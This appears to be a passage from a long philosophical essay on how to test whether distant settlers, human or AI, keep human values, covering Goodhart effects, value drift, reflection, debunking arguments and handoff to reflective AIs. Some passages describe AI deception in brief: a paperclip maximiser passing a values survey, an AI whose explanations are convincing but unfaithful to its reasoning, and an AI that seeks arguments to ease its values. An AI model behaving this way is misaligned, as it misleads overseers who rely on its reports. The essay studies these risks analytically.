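Even with normal errors, the true value can collapse if the range of possible options is limited. Garrabrant's example is a joint normal distribution with everything outside a large circle cut off. Suppose again that the correlation is 0.9, and that the circle is centred on the average with a radius of 5 standard deviations. The cut removes only about three options in 10,000, so nobody who studied ordinary cases would notice it. As the settlers search harder, the true value of their favourite option climbs to about 3 before they reach the boundary. After that, they can raise the proxy further only by giving up true value, which is back to 0 at the highest possible proxy score.

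If the settlers drew options at random, it would take roughly 10²² draws before the expected true value fell below 1. But they wouldn't have to search at random. If they could design the option they wanted, they might reach the boundary on their first attempt.

Yudkowsky's cases look more like this than like rare errors. On Earth, a mind without boredom might behave normally, because food runs out, seasons change and nobody can replay one perfect evening forever. The missing value makes a difference only once the mind has the power to replay that evening. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because the change comes suddenly.

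#### What the mathematics leaves open

There is hardly any evidence on whether the mismatch between human values and some settlers' values would have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues looked at two reward models, programs that score a chatbot's answers during training as a stand-in for human judgement. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. But the models were fairly small and scored short texts, and Kwa and colleagues also note that heavy tails are common in the real world.

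The argument also assumes that the settlers take the option they rate highest. In the example with rare errors, if they chose at random from the 1% of options they rate highest, the expected true value would be about 2.6, compared with 0.2 for their top choice. Settlers who were satisfied with a small share of the star's energy, or who cared a little about what we wanted, could also leave room for our values even if theirs were fragile. For someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering, step 5 is wrong, because a random arrangement of matter contains no suffering and is close to ideal.

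### The argument applies to humans too

Carlsmith's main reply is that the argument applies to people as well as machines. It starts from a slight difference in values, and any two people's values differ slightly. Some of his friends think it would be fine to repeat the best experience forever, or to live in an experience machine. If Yudkowsky is right, giving these friends control of the universe would destroy nearly all value, even though their values are as human as anyone's.

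Philosophies that agree about daily life can disagree completely in extreme cases. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. They give to many of the same charities, but with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's analogy to the San Francisco area's trains. It doesn't matter which line you take from Balboa Park to West Oakland, but after that the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map.

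Taken to its conclusion, the argument applies even to your own future self. Carlsmith points out that you might read a book, fall in love or have a bout of indigestion, and your values might never be exactly the same again. Your later self would then be a slightly different optimiser, and your present self would have to seize control of the universe immediately to keep it from being wasted. Carlsmith doesn't attribute this view to Yudkowsky, and he thinks that lots of humans would do far better than paperclips. He argues that anyone who wants to avoid the absurd conclusion has to weaken a premise or add a factual claim, for example that humans would mostly come to agree if they thought for long enough. Anyone who adds such a claim should check whether it also applies to AIs.

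I find no gap in this reply as a criticism of the general argument, but it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's examples. A future without conscious beings could be worthless even if most small differences between people are harmless. For a content test, the size of a difference therefore matters less than which value is missing. Settlers three units away might build something wonderful if they kept everything on the list of goods, while a difference of only a tenth of a unit could ruin everything if the settlers no longer valued consciousness and the survey didn't ask about it.

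### How far values might drift

The settlers' values may also change after they land. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik notes that medieval peasants might be horrified by modern attitudes to sex, religion and equality. He expects our distant descendants' values to differ from ours as much as ours differ from those of mammals 50 million years ago. He also discusses the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks value drift is regrettable but that we can't prevent it for now.

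Hanson sees several causes of value change. Values change less when they are tied to important, entrenched institutions. Competition spreads whatever values help their holders win. Power shifts between groups at random, individuals change in complicated ways, and whole cultures change together. Growth gives civilisation more influence over almost everything, and technology and wealth affect how fast these changes happen. To Hanson, the overall result looks like a random walk, a series of steps in unpredictable directions, with no obvious limit to how far values can go.

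In a random walk, the typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. Suppose values move one unit per century, where one unit is the typical difference between two people alive today. After 10,000 years the typical distance is 10 units. After 100,000 years, about the time light takes to cross the Milky Way, it is √1000, or about 32 units. Two star systems that drifted independently would by then typically be about 45 units apart.

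The unit per century is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on our other assumptions. If every step went in the same direction, the distance after 100,000 years would be 1,000 units. If something pulled values a tenth of the way back towards their starting point each century, the typical distance would level off at about 2.3 units. Human biology may exert a pull like this. Tomasik suggests that cultures share some core principles partly because human brains are so alike, and he expects software minds to drift faster because their goals are much easier to edit. Values could also change faster if society did. Hanson expects values to change roughly in proportion to everything else in society, and the spread of farming and then industry enormously sped up social change. If a fast digital society packed a century of change into each year, its values would be 32 units from their starting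 point after only a thousand years.

Drift might also end. Tomasik compares a civilisation's goals to a golf ball rolling around until it falls into a hole. Once a civilisation learns to preserve its goals, it will probably keep doing so. If it had a 0.1% chance of learning this each century, it would have a 63% chance of learning it within 100,000 years. But on the random-walk model, its values would typically be about 32 units from ours by the time they stopped changing. Tomasik similarly thinks that future values may be almost completely alien by the time anyone locks them in. He adds that it would be surprising if, of all the life in Earth's history, today's humans were the ones whose values survived for billions of years. I think this argument deserves less weight than he gives it, because no earlier species could store its values in a form that others could copy exactly.

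Exact copying wouldn't end every kind of drift. Hanson argues that even AIs with protected values would be subject to competition and shifts in power. If two groups of settlers started with equal power and never changed their values, but one grew 0.1% faster each year, it would be about 22,000 times as powerful as the other after 10,000 years. An inspector who interviewed individual settlers would find every value intact, even though the slower group's values no longer had any real influence.

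### Why stored content need not decay

Hardware errors are the easiest cause of change to deal with. If each stored copy of a value statement has a 1% chance of an error at a given place, the settlers can keep three copies and use the majority reading. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. Five copies reduce it to about 0.001%.

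The settlers would have to keep repeating the vote and replacing damaged copies before errors built up. If each copy had a 1% chance of an error every century, three copies would have about a 26% chance of failing within 100,000 years. With eleven copies, the chance would be less than one in two million. More efficient codes can be just as reliable with much less storage.

The settlers also need to compute with their values without making mistakes. Forethought describes the simplest method: break a calculation into parts, run each part on several pieces of hardware and pass on the most common answer. The amount of hardware needed to keep the overall error rate constant grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations, so going from a million operations to a million trillion would triple the hardware.

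These calculations assume that errors are independent. A meteor that hits a computer destroys all the copies inside it, so the settlers would have to spread their copies over different places, perhaps on different planets. If the builders wrote a mistake into the original, every copy will have it and the vote will be unanimous. Still, a settlement with ordinary engineering skills could probably keep a text or a stored mind unchanged for as long as it liked. (Passing values on from one generation of minds to the next is a different problem, which belongs with cultural descent.)

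### The same words with a different meaning

An unchanged text can come to mean something else. The American Bill of Rights has banned "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791, when American courts still sentenced thieves to whipping. Almost no American judge would allow a whipping today, but an inspector who compared the 1791 text with the current one would find no difference.

Forethought explains why error correction can't prevent this. Error correction ensures that a program runs correctly, but the program can still change its goals. Settlers have to learn about their new world, and if they store their values as a tangle of habits and intuitions, as humans seem to, learning can change those values. Most goals also depend on other concepts, and it is unclear what happens to a goal when the meaning of those concepts changes. Suppose a charter tells settlers to treat all persons equally.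 If one settler makes a thousand copies of herself, does she get a thousand votes? The charter's writers may never have had an opinion about this.

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) argues that any fixed statement of values will eventually fit the world badly, partly because powerful AI changes the world that the statement describes. One example is an AI trained to be transparent, meaning that it should explain its reasoning clearly. Later it becomes able to give clear and convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its conclusions. "Transparent" could now mean either clear or faithful, and nothing in the original training decides between them. In the other example, which concerns consent, an assistant asks for permission before every important step, but it has become so close to its users that they agree to things they would once have refused.

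He concludes that values have to keep developing in contact with the world. But his examples support the narrower claim that some concepts split when circumstances change. A ban on torturing prisoners might last a very long time before anyone was unsure what it meant.

Settlers who wanted to keep the original meaning could ask someone who knew it. Forethought's suggestion of restarting a stored mind to judge hard cases helps here, but the judge first has to learn enough about the new world to understand the question, and what it learns might sway it. Forethought therefore proposes starting many copies of the judge and giving each one the evidence in a different order. If they all reach the same verdict, the original values probably settle the question. If the verdict depends on which argument came first, they probably don't. An inspector could borrow this procedure and count how many of the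 settlement's important decisions the original values still determine. (Working out whether a changed verdict is drift or learning requires a way to judge the reasoning behind it, which is the subject of the test for reflection.)

Distance also makes it harder to keep interpretations consistent. Forethought thinks an institution with complicated goals would do best to leave their interpretation to a central authority, so that its parts don't slowly come to disagree. Settlers at Proxima would wait 8.4 years for an answer from Earth, so they could still consult it about their constitution, though not about an emergency. Settlers on the far side of the galaxy would wait well over 100,000 years. They would have to interpret the text themselves, and each star system could end up understanding the same words differently.

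### Where the test stops working

If the test requires an exact match in how values are ranked, even the senders would fail it. If the ship travelled at a tenth of the speed of light, someone who helped launch it at 30 would be 72 when it reached Proxima, and few people go that long without changing their minds about anything. A perfect copy of a sender's mind, switched off for the whole trip, would match that sender's launch-day values on arrival, but it would probably fail the test within a few years of waking up and learning about its new home.

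A list of specific goods is more useful, because real payloads could pass or fail it. The settlers would have to care about every item on the list for its own sake, and the distance between their values and those of some group of living humans would have to be no greater than the distances within that group. Both conditions are needed because the distance measure could miss a value that no survey asks about, and the list alone could let through settlers who cared about music a thousand times as much as about their children. The test's main weakness is that whoever writes the list might, like Midas, leave out what they most take for granted, and settlers could then pass without caring about it.

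It is hard to see who would fail a test based on broad dimensions if settlers only needed some position between openness and conservation, and between concern for others and concern for themselves. Researchers have found Schwartz's pattern in every kind of society they have studied, so a colony of monks and a colony of slave-owners would both pass. The inspector could require a particular position, such as caring about others at least as much as the average Dane does, but then a good part of humanity would fail.

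Even the paperclip maximiser might pass this test. It has good reasons to gain power, protect itself, try out new methods and keep the ones that work. It could truthfully rate achievement, security and self-direction highly on a questionnaire about what guides its life. But it values these only as ways to get more paperclips, and a test at this level does not measure why it values them.

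## Testing for human-style reflection

The great-grandson whose reasoning led him to leave the church would fail a content test based on his great-grandmother's values. He would pass a reflection test, which assesses how a mind revises its values, regardless of the conclusions it reaches.

Testing for human-style reflection suits senders who expect to be wrong about something but can't say what. They wouldn't want their mistakes enforced at Proxima for a million years, and they might prefer a settlement that can find mistakes to one that keeps their list of values. The test starts with the settlers' actual values at launch. Their considered values are those they have reached so far through reflection, and their idealised values are those they would reach at the end of it, if it has an end.

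### Three descriptions of the process

John Rawls gave the best-known description of how people revise their moral views, and called the goal reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls his method the dominant one in moral and political philosophy. You begin with considered judgements, the ones you make when you know the relevant facts, are calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. You then look for general principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, you revise one or the other until they agree. Suppose a settler believes that people must always keep their promises, but also that it would be right to miss a promised dinner to pull a child out of a failing airlock. She will probably add an exception to the principle, though she could instead keep the principle and change her judgement about the dinner.

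In the narrow version of the method, she may make only minor changes to her original judgements. In the wide version, which Rawls favoured, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for them and anything relevant from psychology, economics or other sciences, and she can give up any of those judgements. Rawls accepted that this might produce "a radical shift" in someone's sense of justice. He doubted that anyone could finish, since it would mean considering every principle that might plausibly fit. The revisers would fail a test that used the narrow version but could pass one that used the wide version.

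Philosophers also disagree about which judgements to include in reflective equilibrium. Rawls would discard any that a person makes with hesitation. But someone with far-right convictions may feel only a faint pull towards equality and liberty, and discarding faint judgements would remove the ones most likely to change their mind. The method is also vague, despite its popularity. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, found almost no earlier attempts to state it formally, so an inspector would have no agreed way to measure how close a settlement had come to equilibrium.

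According to ideal-advisor theories, what is good for you depends on what a better-informed version of you would want for you. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who thought that if someone knows two things well and prefers one of them, moral considerations aside, that one does more for their well-being. Henry Sidgwick asked for a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of what getting each option would be like. These are mostly theories of what is good for one person, so applying them to a civilisation is a stretch. It is also unclear whether anyone could have such a forecast. Sobel once pointed out that after you have had many first kisses, you can no longer find out what another one would be like for someone who had never kissed anyone.

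Yudkowsky's proposal covers everybody at once. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, suggested that a superintelligent AI should work out what humanity would want under better conditions, and act on the wishes that people would then share. He spells out four conditions:

- We know more. Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense he wants box B.
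- We think faster, which also covers thinking better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, see a simpler way and prefer it.
- We are more like the people we wish we were. Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates him, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified that he had ever wanted to do it.
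- We have "grown up farther together". The AI should predict how people would develop in each other's company, since nobody forms their values alone in a padded cell.

Yudkowsky also gives rough measures of how far to trust the result. Spread is how unpredictable the result is, and muddle is how much it contradicts itself. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. The person would accept a short-distance wish as soon as someone explained it and a medium-distance wish after long education and argument, but would not understand a long-distance wish.

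Yudkowsky thinks that distance should weaken an instruction to do something much faster than an instruction to stop. An 80% chance that our remote future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we couldn't follow would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes we have. The revisers' conclusion that it is always wrong to create a being that can suffer is an instruction to stop, and it is at most at medium distance, since people today can understand it. But Yudkowsky wants more agreement before ruling out a wide range of futures than a narrow one, and this conclusion rules out nearly every future that humans have ever hoped for.

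### Five things an inspector could check

An inspector could study how the people of a settlement change their minds, even though nobody can interview an idealised self. All three accounts have the same five parts, though the details differ.

| Part | Reflective equilibrium | Ideal advisor | Extrapolated volition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting commitments | A person's considered judgements | A person's desires | The minds of all living humans |
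| Admissible inputs | Any relevant principle, argument or background theory | An accurate sense of what each option would be like | Facts, more and better thinking, other people's influence |
| Ways of revising | Adjust principles and judgements to each other | Let desires respond to the information | Predict how people would change, and how they would want to |
| Social setting | None required | None required | Everyone develops together |
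| Stopping rule | Principles and judgements agree | The advisor is fully informed | Act only where people's wishes agree |

The inspector would need records from the launch to identify the settlers' starting commitments. The most useful document on their inputs might be a list of what they are forbidden to read or discuss. To see how they revise, the inspector could pick fifty changes in the law and check what reasons the settlers gave at the time, and whether anyone changed sides without being threatened after hearing those reasons. The inspector would also examine the social setting, including how many minds think independently and what happens to those that disagree. To find out where reflection stops, the inspector would ask which questions the settlers regard as closed and what it would take to reopen one.

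These checks are necessary because any settlement can claim to reflect, whether or not it does. Yudkowsky remarks that he could call a process a "volition-extrapolating dynamic" even if it imagined Fred replaced by a potted plant and decoded the plant's waving leaves.

### Which parts are human

Forethought lists the usual causes of change in human values: hunger and other bodily conditions, ageing, social pressure, and new information or arguments. Only the last looks much like reflection. The others may be more typically human, but few senders would insist that settlers' values change with age or hunger.

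Argument and the search for consistency have the opposite problem, because any competent reasoner can use them. The paperclip maximiser could argue about whether a bent paperclip still counts, compare its principles with its judgements about particular clips, and reach a perfect reflective equilibrium.

A better candidate for the human part of reflection is what a mind finds convincing. In reflective equilibrium, a principle, however elegant, changes a person's views only if that person finds it convincing. Most humans resist any theory that tells them to let a child drown in front of them, and will look for the faulty premise. Another mind might follow the same rules of argument, feel no resistance and accept the theory. So a test for human-style reflection has to examine which considerations persuade the settlers, as well as whether they argue fairly.

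Human societies also change their views partly because people die. People who won't change their minds die, and younger people who never shared their views take over. Settlers who never die would need some other way to overcome their own stubbornness. It is hard to say whether a settlement without generations has lost part of human reflection or just a crude substitute for it.

### Why listen to an idealised self?

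Some senders will want the settlers not only to follow a human process but also to hold the values that humanity itself would have reached under ideal conditions. Carlsmith is sympathetic to the idea that your idealised self determines what you should value, but he sees three problems with it.

The first problem is circularity. Someone has to say which way of idealising a person is the right one. Answering "the one you would choose if you were idealised" assumes we already know which way is right, like telling a group to choose its voting system by using the best voting system. An idealised self's approval of the process that produced it is weak evidence that the process was right, since a skilled brainwasher could turn you into a paperclip maximiser who approved of the brainwashing. You could appeal to your present views about how to reflect, but those may conflict, and you might be wrong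 about them too.

The second problem is indeterminacy. A novel might contain no falsehoods and still reliably turn altruists into egoists. It is unclear whether an altruist's idealised self should have read it, since the altruist would call the change brainwashing before reading it and growing up afterwards. There is also no obvious place to stop. If your values are whatever ten copies of you would agree on after a thousand years of thought, there is no obvious reason to choose those numbers over a hundred copies and a billion years.

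Carlsmith imagines meeting a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It shows him its favourite world, where light bounces between tiny mirrors in patterns that compute something he has no concept for. The world probably isn't conscious. He would rather have a field of happy puppies. His other self tells him gravely that this would be a ridiculous mistake, and he can't tell whether it has seen something precious or its values have gone wrong.

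The third problem is passivity. A person who always tries to do what their idealised self would do never really decides anything. Even in the ideal position, with every fact available, they would ask what they would choose in that position, and the answer depends on what they choose. At some point somebody has to make a choice that isn't an attempt to match a standard. Carlsmith therefore treats idealised selves as advisers whom he may ignore. One of his friends was upset to think that his own idealised self might resemble Voldemort, and Carlsmith's answer is that the friend could reject that self.

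Idealised values could still be useful to an inspector despite these problems. Carlsmith thinks his possible idealised selves might disagree about a lot but still agree that spending the universe's resources on eating bricks or torturing cats would be a mistake. So an inspector could fail a settlement for doing what almost no idealised human would want, but would find it much harder to confirm that a settlement had exactly the right values.

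#### Enoch's question and Sobel's reply

The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks our desires determine what is good for us should idealise those desires. Sobel explains Enoch's argument with the example of a watch. It makes sense to change a watch's battery because there is a correct time and a working watch is more likely to show it. If the time were whatever your watch showed, a flat battery couldn't make it wrong. Enoch argues that improving someone's desires likewise makes sense if there are independent facts about what is good for them. If their desires determine what is good for them, improving those desires looks like a way to get the answers we wanted.

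Sobel replies that what the options are like is an independent matter that we can get right or wrong. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, you might vary the order of the flavours and let them clean their palate between tastings, and you can do this without any view about which flavour they ought to like best. A desire based on a false picture of something is, in a sense, a desire for the thing as imagined, and better information makes it a desire for the thing as it is.

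Sobel's argument is a good defence of giving people accurate information, but it doesn't support all the changes most idealisers want. Making someone calmer, kinder or more consistent goes beyond telling them what the ice cream tastes like. Carlsmith notes that idealisation is most convincing in cases of plain factual error, such as a man who wants his puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is an unconscious robot. Sobel's argument gives an inspector reason to care whether settlers know what they are choosing, but no reason to trust 10,000 years of moral argument over ten years of it.

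### The same two arguments in two orders

Suppose two star systems begin with copies of the same settlers. They hold three commitments, with different strengths out of ten:

- A surgeon may operate on an unconscious stranger to save their life, even if the operation might leave them in lasting pain (9).
- Nobody may put someone else at risk of serious harm without their consent (6).
- It is fine to create minds that can suffer, provided they will probably be glad to exist (5).

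The settlers follow a reasonable rule that when an argument shows two commitments conflict, they give up the weaker one and accept what follows from the stronger. Settlers in both systems eventually hear the same two arguments. The argument from birth is that a mind that doesn't exist yet can't consent to the risks of existing. The argument from surgery is that an unconscious stranger can't consent to an operation.

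The settlers in the first system hear the argument from birth first. The consent rule outweighs the view that creating minds is fine, by 6 to 5, so they stop creating anyone who can suffer. Three hundred years later they hear the argument from surgery, and the consent rule is outweighed by 9 to 6. But by then everyone has long lived with the ban on new minds and values it for its own sake, at a strength of 8, so they keep it even after giving up the rule that led to it.

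Settlers in the second system hear the argument from surgery first and drop the consent rule. The argument from birth depends on that rule, so it doesn't persuade them when they hear it later, and they go on creating minds. Settlers in both systems have heard the same arguments and followed the same rule in responding to them, yet the second system may have trillions of inhabitants while the first still has only its founders.

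An obvious fix is for a system to review its earlier decisions whenever it abandons a commitment. If the first system did this within a week, it would probably lift the ban. After 300 years it might not, because by then the ban would have more support than the view it replaced. On most versions of reflective equilibrium, a judgement counts because someone holds it, however they came to hold it.

Forethought's method of consulting stored copies could reveal such effects of order. Twenty arguments have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, but a random sample is enough. If a thousand copies each heard the arguments in a random order, their verdicts would show what share of all orders lead to a given verdict, to within about three percentage points. But copies that hear every argument in one afternoon don't have 300 years to get used to a ban, so the experiment could miss what made the two systems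 diverge.

### Telling drift from learning

Forethought suggests three signs that a mind has drifted, and not just learned, after taking in new information:

1. The original values were so clear that any sensible listener would see that the new ones contradict them.
2. There is a short but faithful summary of the new values, or of the thinking behind them, that would convince the earlier mind that the later one had broken a rule it never wanted broken.
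3. The verdict depends on the order in which the mind met the arguments, or on something else that the mind itself thinks should be irrelevant.

The revisers probably don't show the first sign. They started from human ethics, which has never been clear about whether anyone should create beings that can suffer. Most people have children without asking the question. If the builders had written "always be willing to create new people", the contradiction would be plain, but nothing in the case suggests they did.

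The second sign is harder to apply. Most people today would reject the revisers' conclusion, but that doesn't mean they are confident that it breaks a rule they never wanted broken. Many would admit that they had never ruled it out. The earlier mind's reaction also depends heavily on how the change is summarized. Forethought suggests assigning AIs to search for accurate summaries that would make the earlier mind object, but such a search could probably find one for almost any large moral change. For example, a medieval bishop who was told, truthfully, that his successors let heretics preach and charge interest on loans might be confident that we had drifted, even though most of us would say that we had learned.

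Testing for the third sign would require rerunning the revisers' reflection in different orders. If they usually reached a different conclusion, they couldn't claim that the original values required the one they first reached, though it might still be right. Reaching the same conclusion every time would be better evidence of learning, but an idea that takes over every mind that considers it would produce the same result. Carlsmith worries that such an idea might take over every version of a person who tried to learn everything.

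The revisers don't clearly show any of the three signs, though it remains open whether they show the second and third. A settlement could also avoid all three by banning philosophy, as the settlers under the fixed charter might. It would then fail a test for reflection because of the ban, so the test must check for more than the absence of the three signs.

### Would reflection converge?

The order of arguments would matter less if everyone who thought for long enough reached the same conclusions. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill examine the reasons to hope for this and find most of them weak.

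One reason is that people already agree on a lot. People with very different outlooks still want health, wealth and freedom, and many moral disputes are really about facts, such as what would happen if a country legalised euthanasia. Advanced AI could settle many of these factual questions and point out mistakes in reasoning. It might also let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each millions of years long.

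But health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so people who agree on them may still have different ultimate goals. As with the two kinds of utilitarian, the agreement could end once people had the power to pursue those goals directly. People also agree partly to avoid the consequences of disagreeing. In 1890, after heavy pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church reported a revelation and the church gave up polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

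People also haven't reflected very much yet. Forethought compares them to walkers who have gone only 10 metres from the same spot, so they are bound to be close together. Two walkers whose directions differ by one degree are about 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres and about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles.

Moral progress is another reason for hope. Most of the world has turned against slavery, and even dictatorships now claim to be democracies. However, people with modern values will tend to think that history has been moving in the right direction. Jackson and Medvedev's finding that national values have diverged also makes the trend look less steady. Some things have got worse even by many modern standards. Factory farms did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 people were slaughtering more than 70 billion land animals a year. Many oppressed groups won better treatment by campaigning for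 it. Chickens can't campaign, and neither can minds that don't exist yet or minds designed never to complain.

Forethought's main argument applies whether or not there are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. If there are, they may well be strange, and people might learn them without wanting to act on them. For example, you might suspect that years of ethical study would lead you to stop giving your partner's interests special weight, but you might still buy them a birthday present. If there are no such truths, it is hard to see what would bring different people's reflection together. Two people could both become convinced that only pleasure matters and still disagree about which of countless experiences is the most pleasant. They would also have to agree on how to reflect, including how much weight to give to simplicity against intuition. If they had an independent 90% chance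 of agreeing on each of twenty such questions, they would agree on all of them only about 12% of the time.

What a sender can conclude from a passed reflection test depends on which of three situations we are in:

- If all reasoning beings would converge, the revisers' human origins made no difference, and aliens would reach the same conclusions.
- If humans would converge but other minds wouldn't, it matters a great deal how human the revisers' starting point was, and how human their sense of what is convincing.
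- If even humans wouldn't converge, a pass shows that the settlers thought carefully in a human way. It gives the sender little reason to expect to like the result.

Forethought's arguments make the third situation look most likely, at least for questions of detail. Senders who would be content with that situation care about reflection for its own sake.

### Arguments about where values came from

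Settlers who keep thinking will eventually ask why they have their values. Philosophers call one kind of answer an evolutionary debunking argument. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain it with a thought experiment. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. A debunking argument applies the same reasoning to our values, on the grounds that natural selection shaped them and favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not it was morally true.

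Local versions of the argument apply only to particular values, such as the desire for revenge or the preference for our own species, while global versions apply to all moral values. Dale and Saad think the global versions are the least plausible, but if one succeeded, it would also undermine any judgement about what should replace our values, because that judgement would have the same origin.

Dale and Saad explain that defining moral truth as whatever we would accept after reflection doesn't protect moral beliefs from evolutionary debunking arguments, because fully informed reflection includes those arguments. Suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, and would give up that belief on learning how evolution produced it. If the truth is whatever survives fully informed reflection, the belief is false, and the facts about evolution are evidence against it.

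Letting AI settlers respond to these arguments is risky, but so is trying to stop them. The premises are scattered throughout human writing on biology and ethics, so builders would struggle to remove them all. An AI might also notice the gap and infer that its values wouldn't survive what had been removed. But an AI that responds freely could go too far. It might rightly give up a bias against other species because the bias comes from tribal feeling, and then stop treating friends and family as important for the same reason. It might also look for arguments that would leave it with values that are easier to satisfy.

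Dale and Saad would rather have AIs that change too little than too much, because responding badly to a debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, while responding correctly won't make a dangerous one safe. They suggest a parliament of AIs with deliberately different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of them agree. As a trial, they propose giving three copies of the language model GPT-4 different moral views and showing them invented evidence that evolution explains away the belief that early death is bad. The copies would then vote on whether to kill an imaginary person in return for a slightly larger budget, and all three would have to vote yes for the killing to go ahead.

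If a bad argument had an independent 10% chance of persuading each of three members, it would persuade all three once in a thousand tries. The risk could be close to 10% if the members were copies of one model and found the same arguments convincing. The design also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which it may not be for a settlement in its first years on an asteroid.

### Handing decisions to AIs that reflect

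The most ambitious proposal is to rely on AI reflection for most of the universe. Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that people should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions, as long as those AIs change their values in response to moral argument. (The author is a pseudonymous blogger who wrote this as a visiting scholar at Forethought.) AIs could be more virtuous than people, know more and decide faster. Every past society has made terrible moral mistakes, so ours probably has too, and AIs that kept current human values would preserve those mistakes.

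The essay compares an ideal future, one based on a compromise between reasonable moral views, and one that nobody steers. It offers personal guesses that the compromise has less than a tenth of the ideal's value, and that the unsteered future has less than a tenth of the compromise's. These guesses draw on the same idea that small flaws can remove most of the future's value.

Before any handoff, Bentham's Bulldog wants strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming, and wants them tested first on smaller decisions, such as running a company. The AIs should also have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, be better at philosophy than the best humans, and be willing to keep revising their values. To test their philosophical ability, people could survey professional philosophers and design benchmarks. Once satisfied, people could ask the AIs whether there are any objective moral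 truths.

This runs into Carlsmith's circularity, because philosophers would have to choose the AIs by the standards that the AIs are supposed to improve. The essay compares human vetoes over wiser AIs to a beginner's veto over the moves of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen. Unlike a chess game, though, an argument about population ethics has no winner that observers can identify.

Bentham's Bulldog answers the objection that reflective AIs might end up with alien values by arguing that the alternatives are no better. Either people lock in current values, which would be frightening, or values drift over long periods and become alien anyway. But values can also keep changing without ever going very far if something pulls them back towards their starting point, as in the model that levelled off at 2.3 units.

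Bentham's Bulldog also proposes a deal. Humans would keep full control of the solar system and a large share of other resources, and current values would govern nearby space. Reflective AIs would use distant space for whatever is best. Most people care little about what happens in distant galaxies, as long as nobody builds torture chambers there, so each side could get most of what it wants. *Convergence and Compromise* had already described a similar division, in which people with common-sense values get the Milky Way and total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of well-being, get every other galaxy within reach.

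In effect, the deal uses a content test near home and a reflection test far away. Someone would have to draw the border between the two regions before the first launch. Proxima would be on the human side of a border around the Milky Way, but could be on either side of one just beyond the solar system. The border might not satisfy everyone. Bentham's Bulldog admits that many people would be horrified if the best use of distant space turned out to be a vast population whose lives were barely worth living.

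At least one AI company has already written something similar. In guidance that Bentham's Bulldog quotes with approval, Anthropic hopes that its Claude models will follow the true universal ethics if there is one. If there isn't, it hopes they will follow whatever consensus would emerge as humanity's moral traditions grow in ways that people endorse. If there is no such consensus, it hopes they will follow the ideals in the document, as people committed to those ideals would refine them. A probe carrying such a mind would leave Earth with instructions to reflect, and its builders would not know which of the three standards it would follow.

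### Too easy and too hard

Settlers would pass a usable reflection test if they began with values that some group of humans held, and changed them for reasons that they could explain and that many humans would find at least tempting. Dissenters would also have to be free to speak, and the settlers able to reopen any question. The senders' grandchildren would probably pass, and the revisers might too. Whether humans today would approve of the outcome is a separate test.

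A trivial test for human-style reflection would pass any system that changes its behaviour in response to experience, including a spam filter or a paperclip maximiser that finds a better way to bend wire. If the test also required a change in values, a program that picks new goals at random would still pass. None of these systems changes because it has found a reason to think it was wrong about what matters.

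In the impossible version of the test, only a human brain in a human society can pass. Every machine mind fails, however carefully it reasons. Children raised from embryos by machines would also fail, because they would have human brains but no human society. If "human society" means one like the senders' own, the senders' grandchildren may fail too, because they will have argued with AI advisers all their lives and some of their deepest beliefs will have come from conversations that no human took part in.

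## Testing for cultural descent

Even grandchildren who got their deepest beliefs from AI advisers would pass a test for cultural descent. A settlement passes if an unbroken chain of teaching, copying or design leads back from it to human culture. It makes no difference what the settlers now value or how they came to value it. (Where the test has to mention values at all, it means the actual values that each generation holds.)

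People care about descent in ordinary life. A daughter who rejects her father's religion and politics is still his daughter, and he may still leave her the house. Some senders will feel the same way about Proxima and will prefer to have heirs there, even disappointing ones, over excellent strangers.

### Culture without biology, and biology without culture

A child born in Seoul and adopted by a couple in Stockholm has Korean ancestors and a Swedish upbringing. AI settlers would have a human upbringing but no human ancestors, and for some people that is enough. Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, the highest in computer science, compares AIs to children and sees nothing sacred about human DNA, according to *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Slashdot's digest of a newspaper article.

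Others want our successors to have a closer tie to us than upbringing. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, points out that many people who oppose AI replacing us still want "posthumans" to take over from our species. They want these posthumans to be transformed human beings, such as people who have merged with machines or uploaded their minds.

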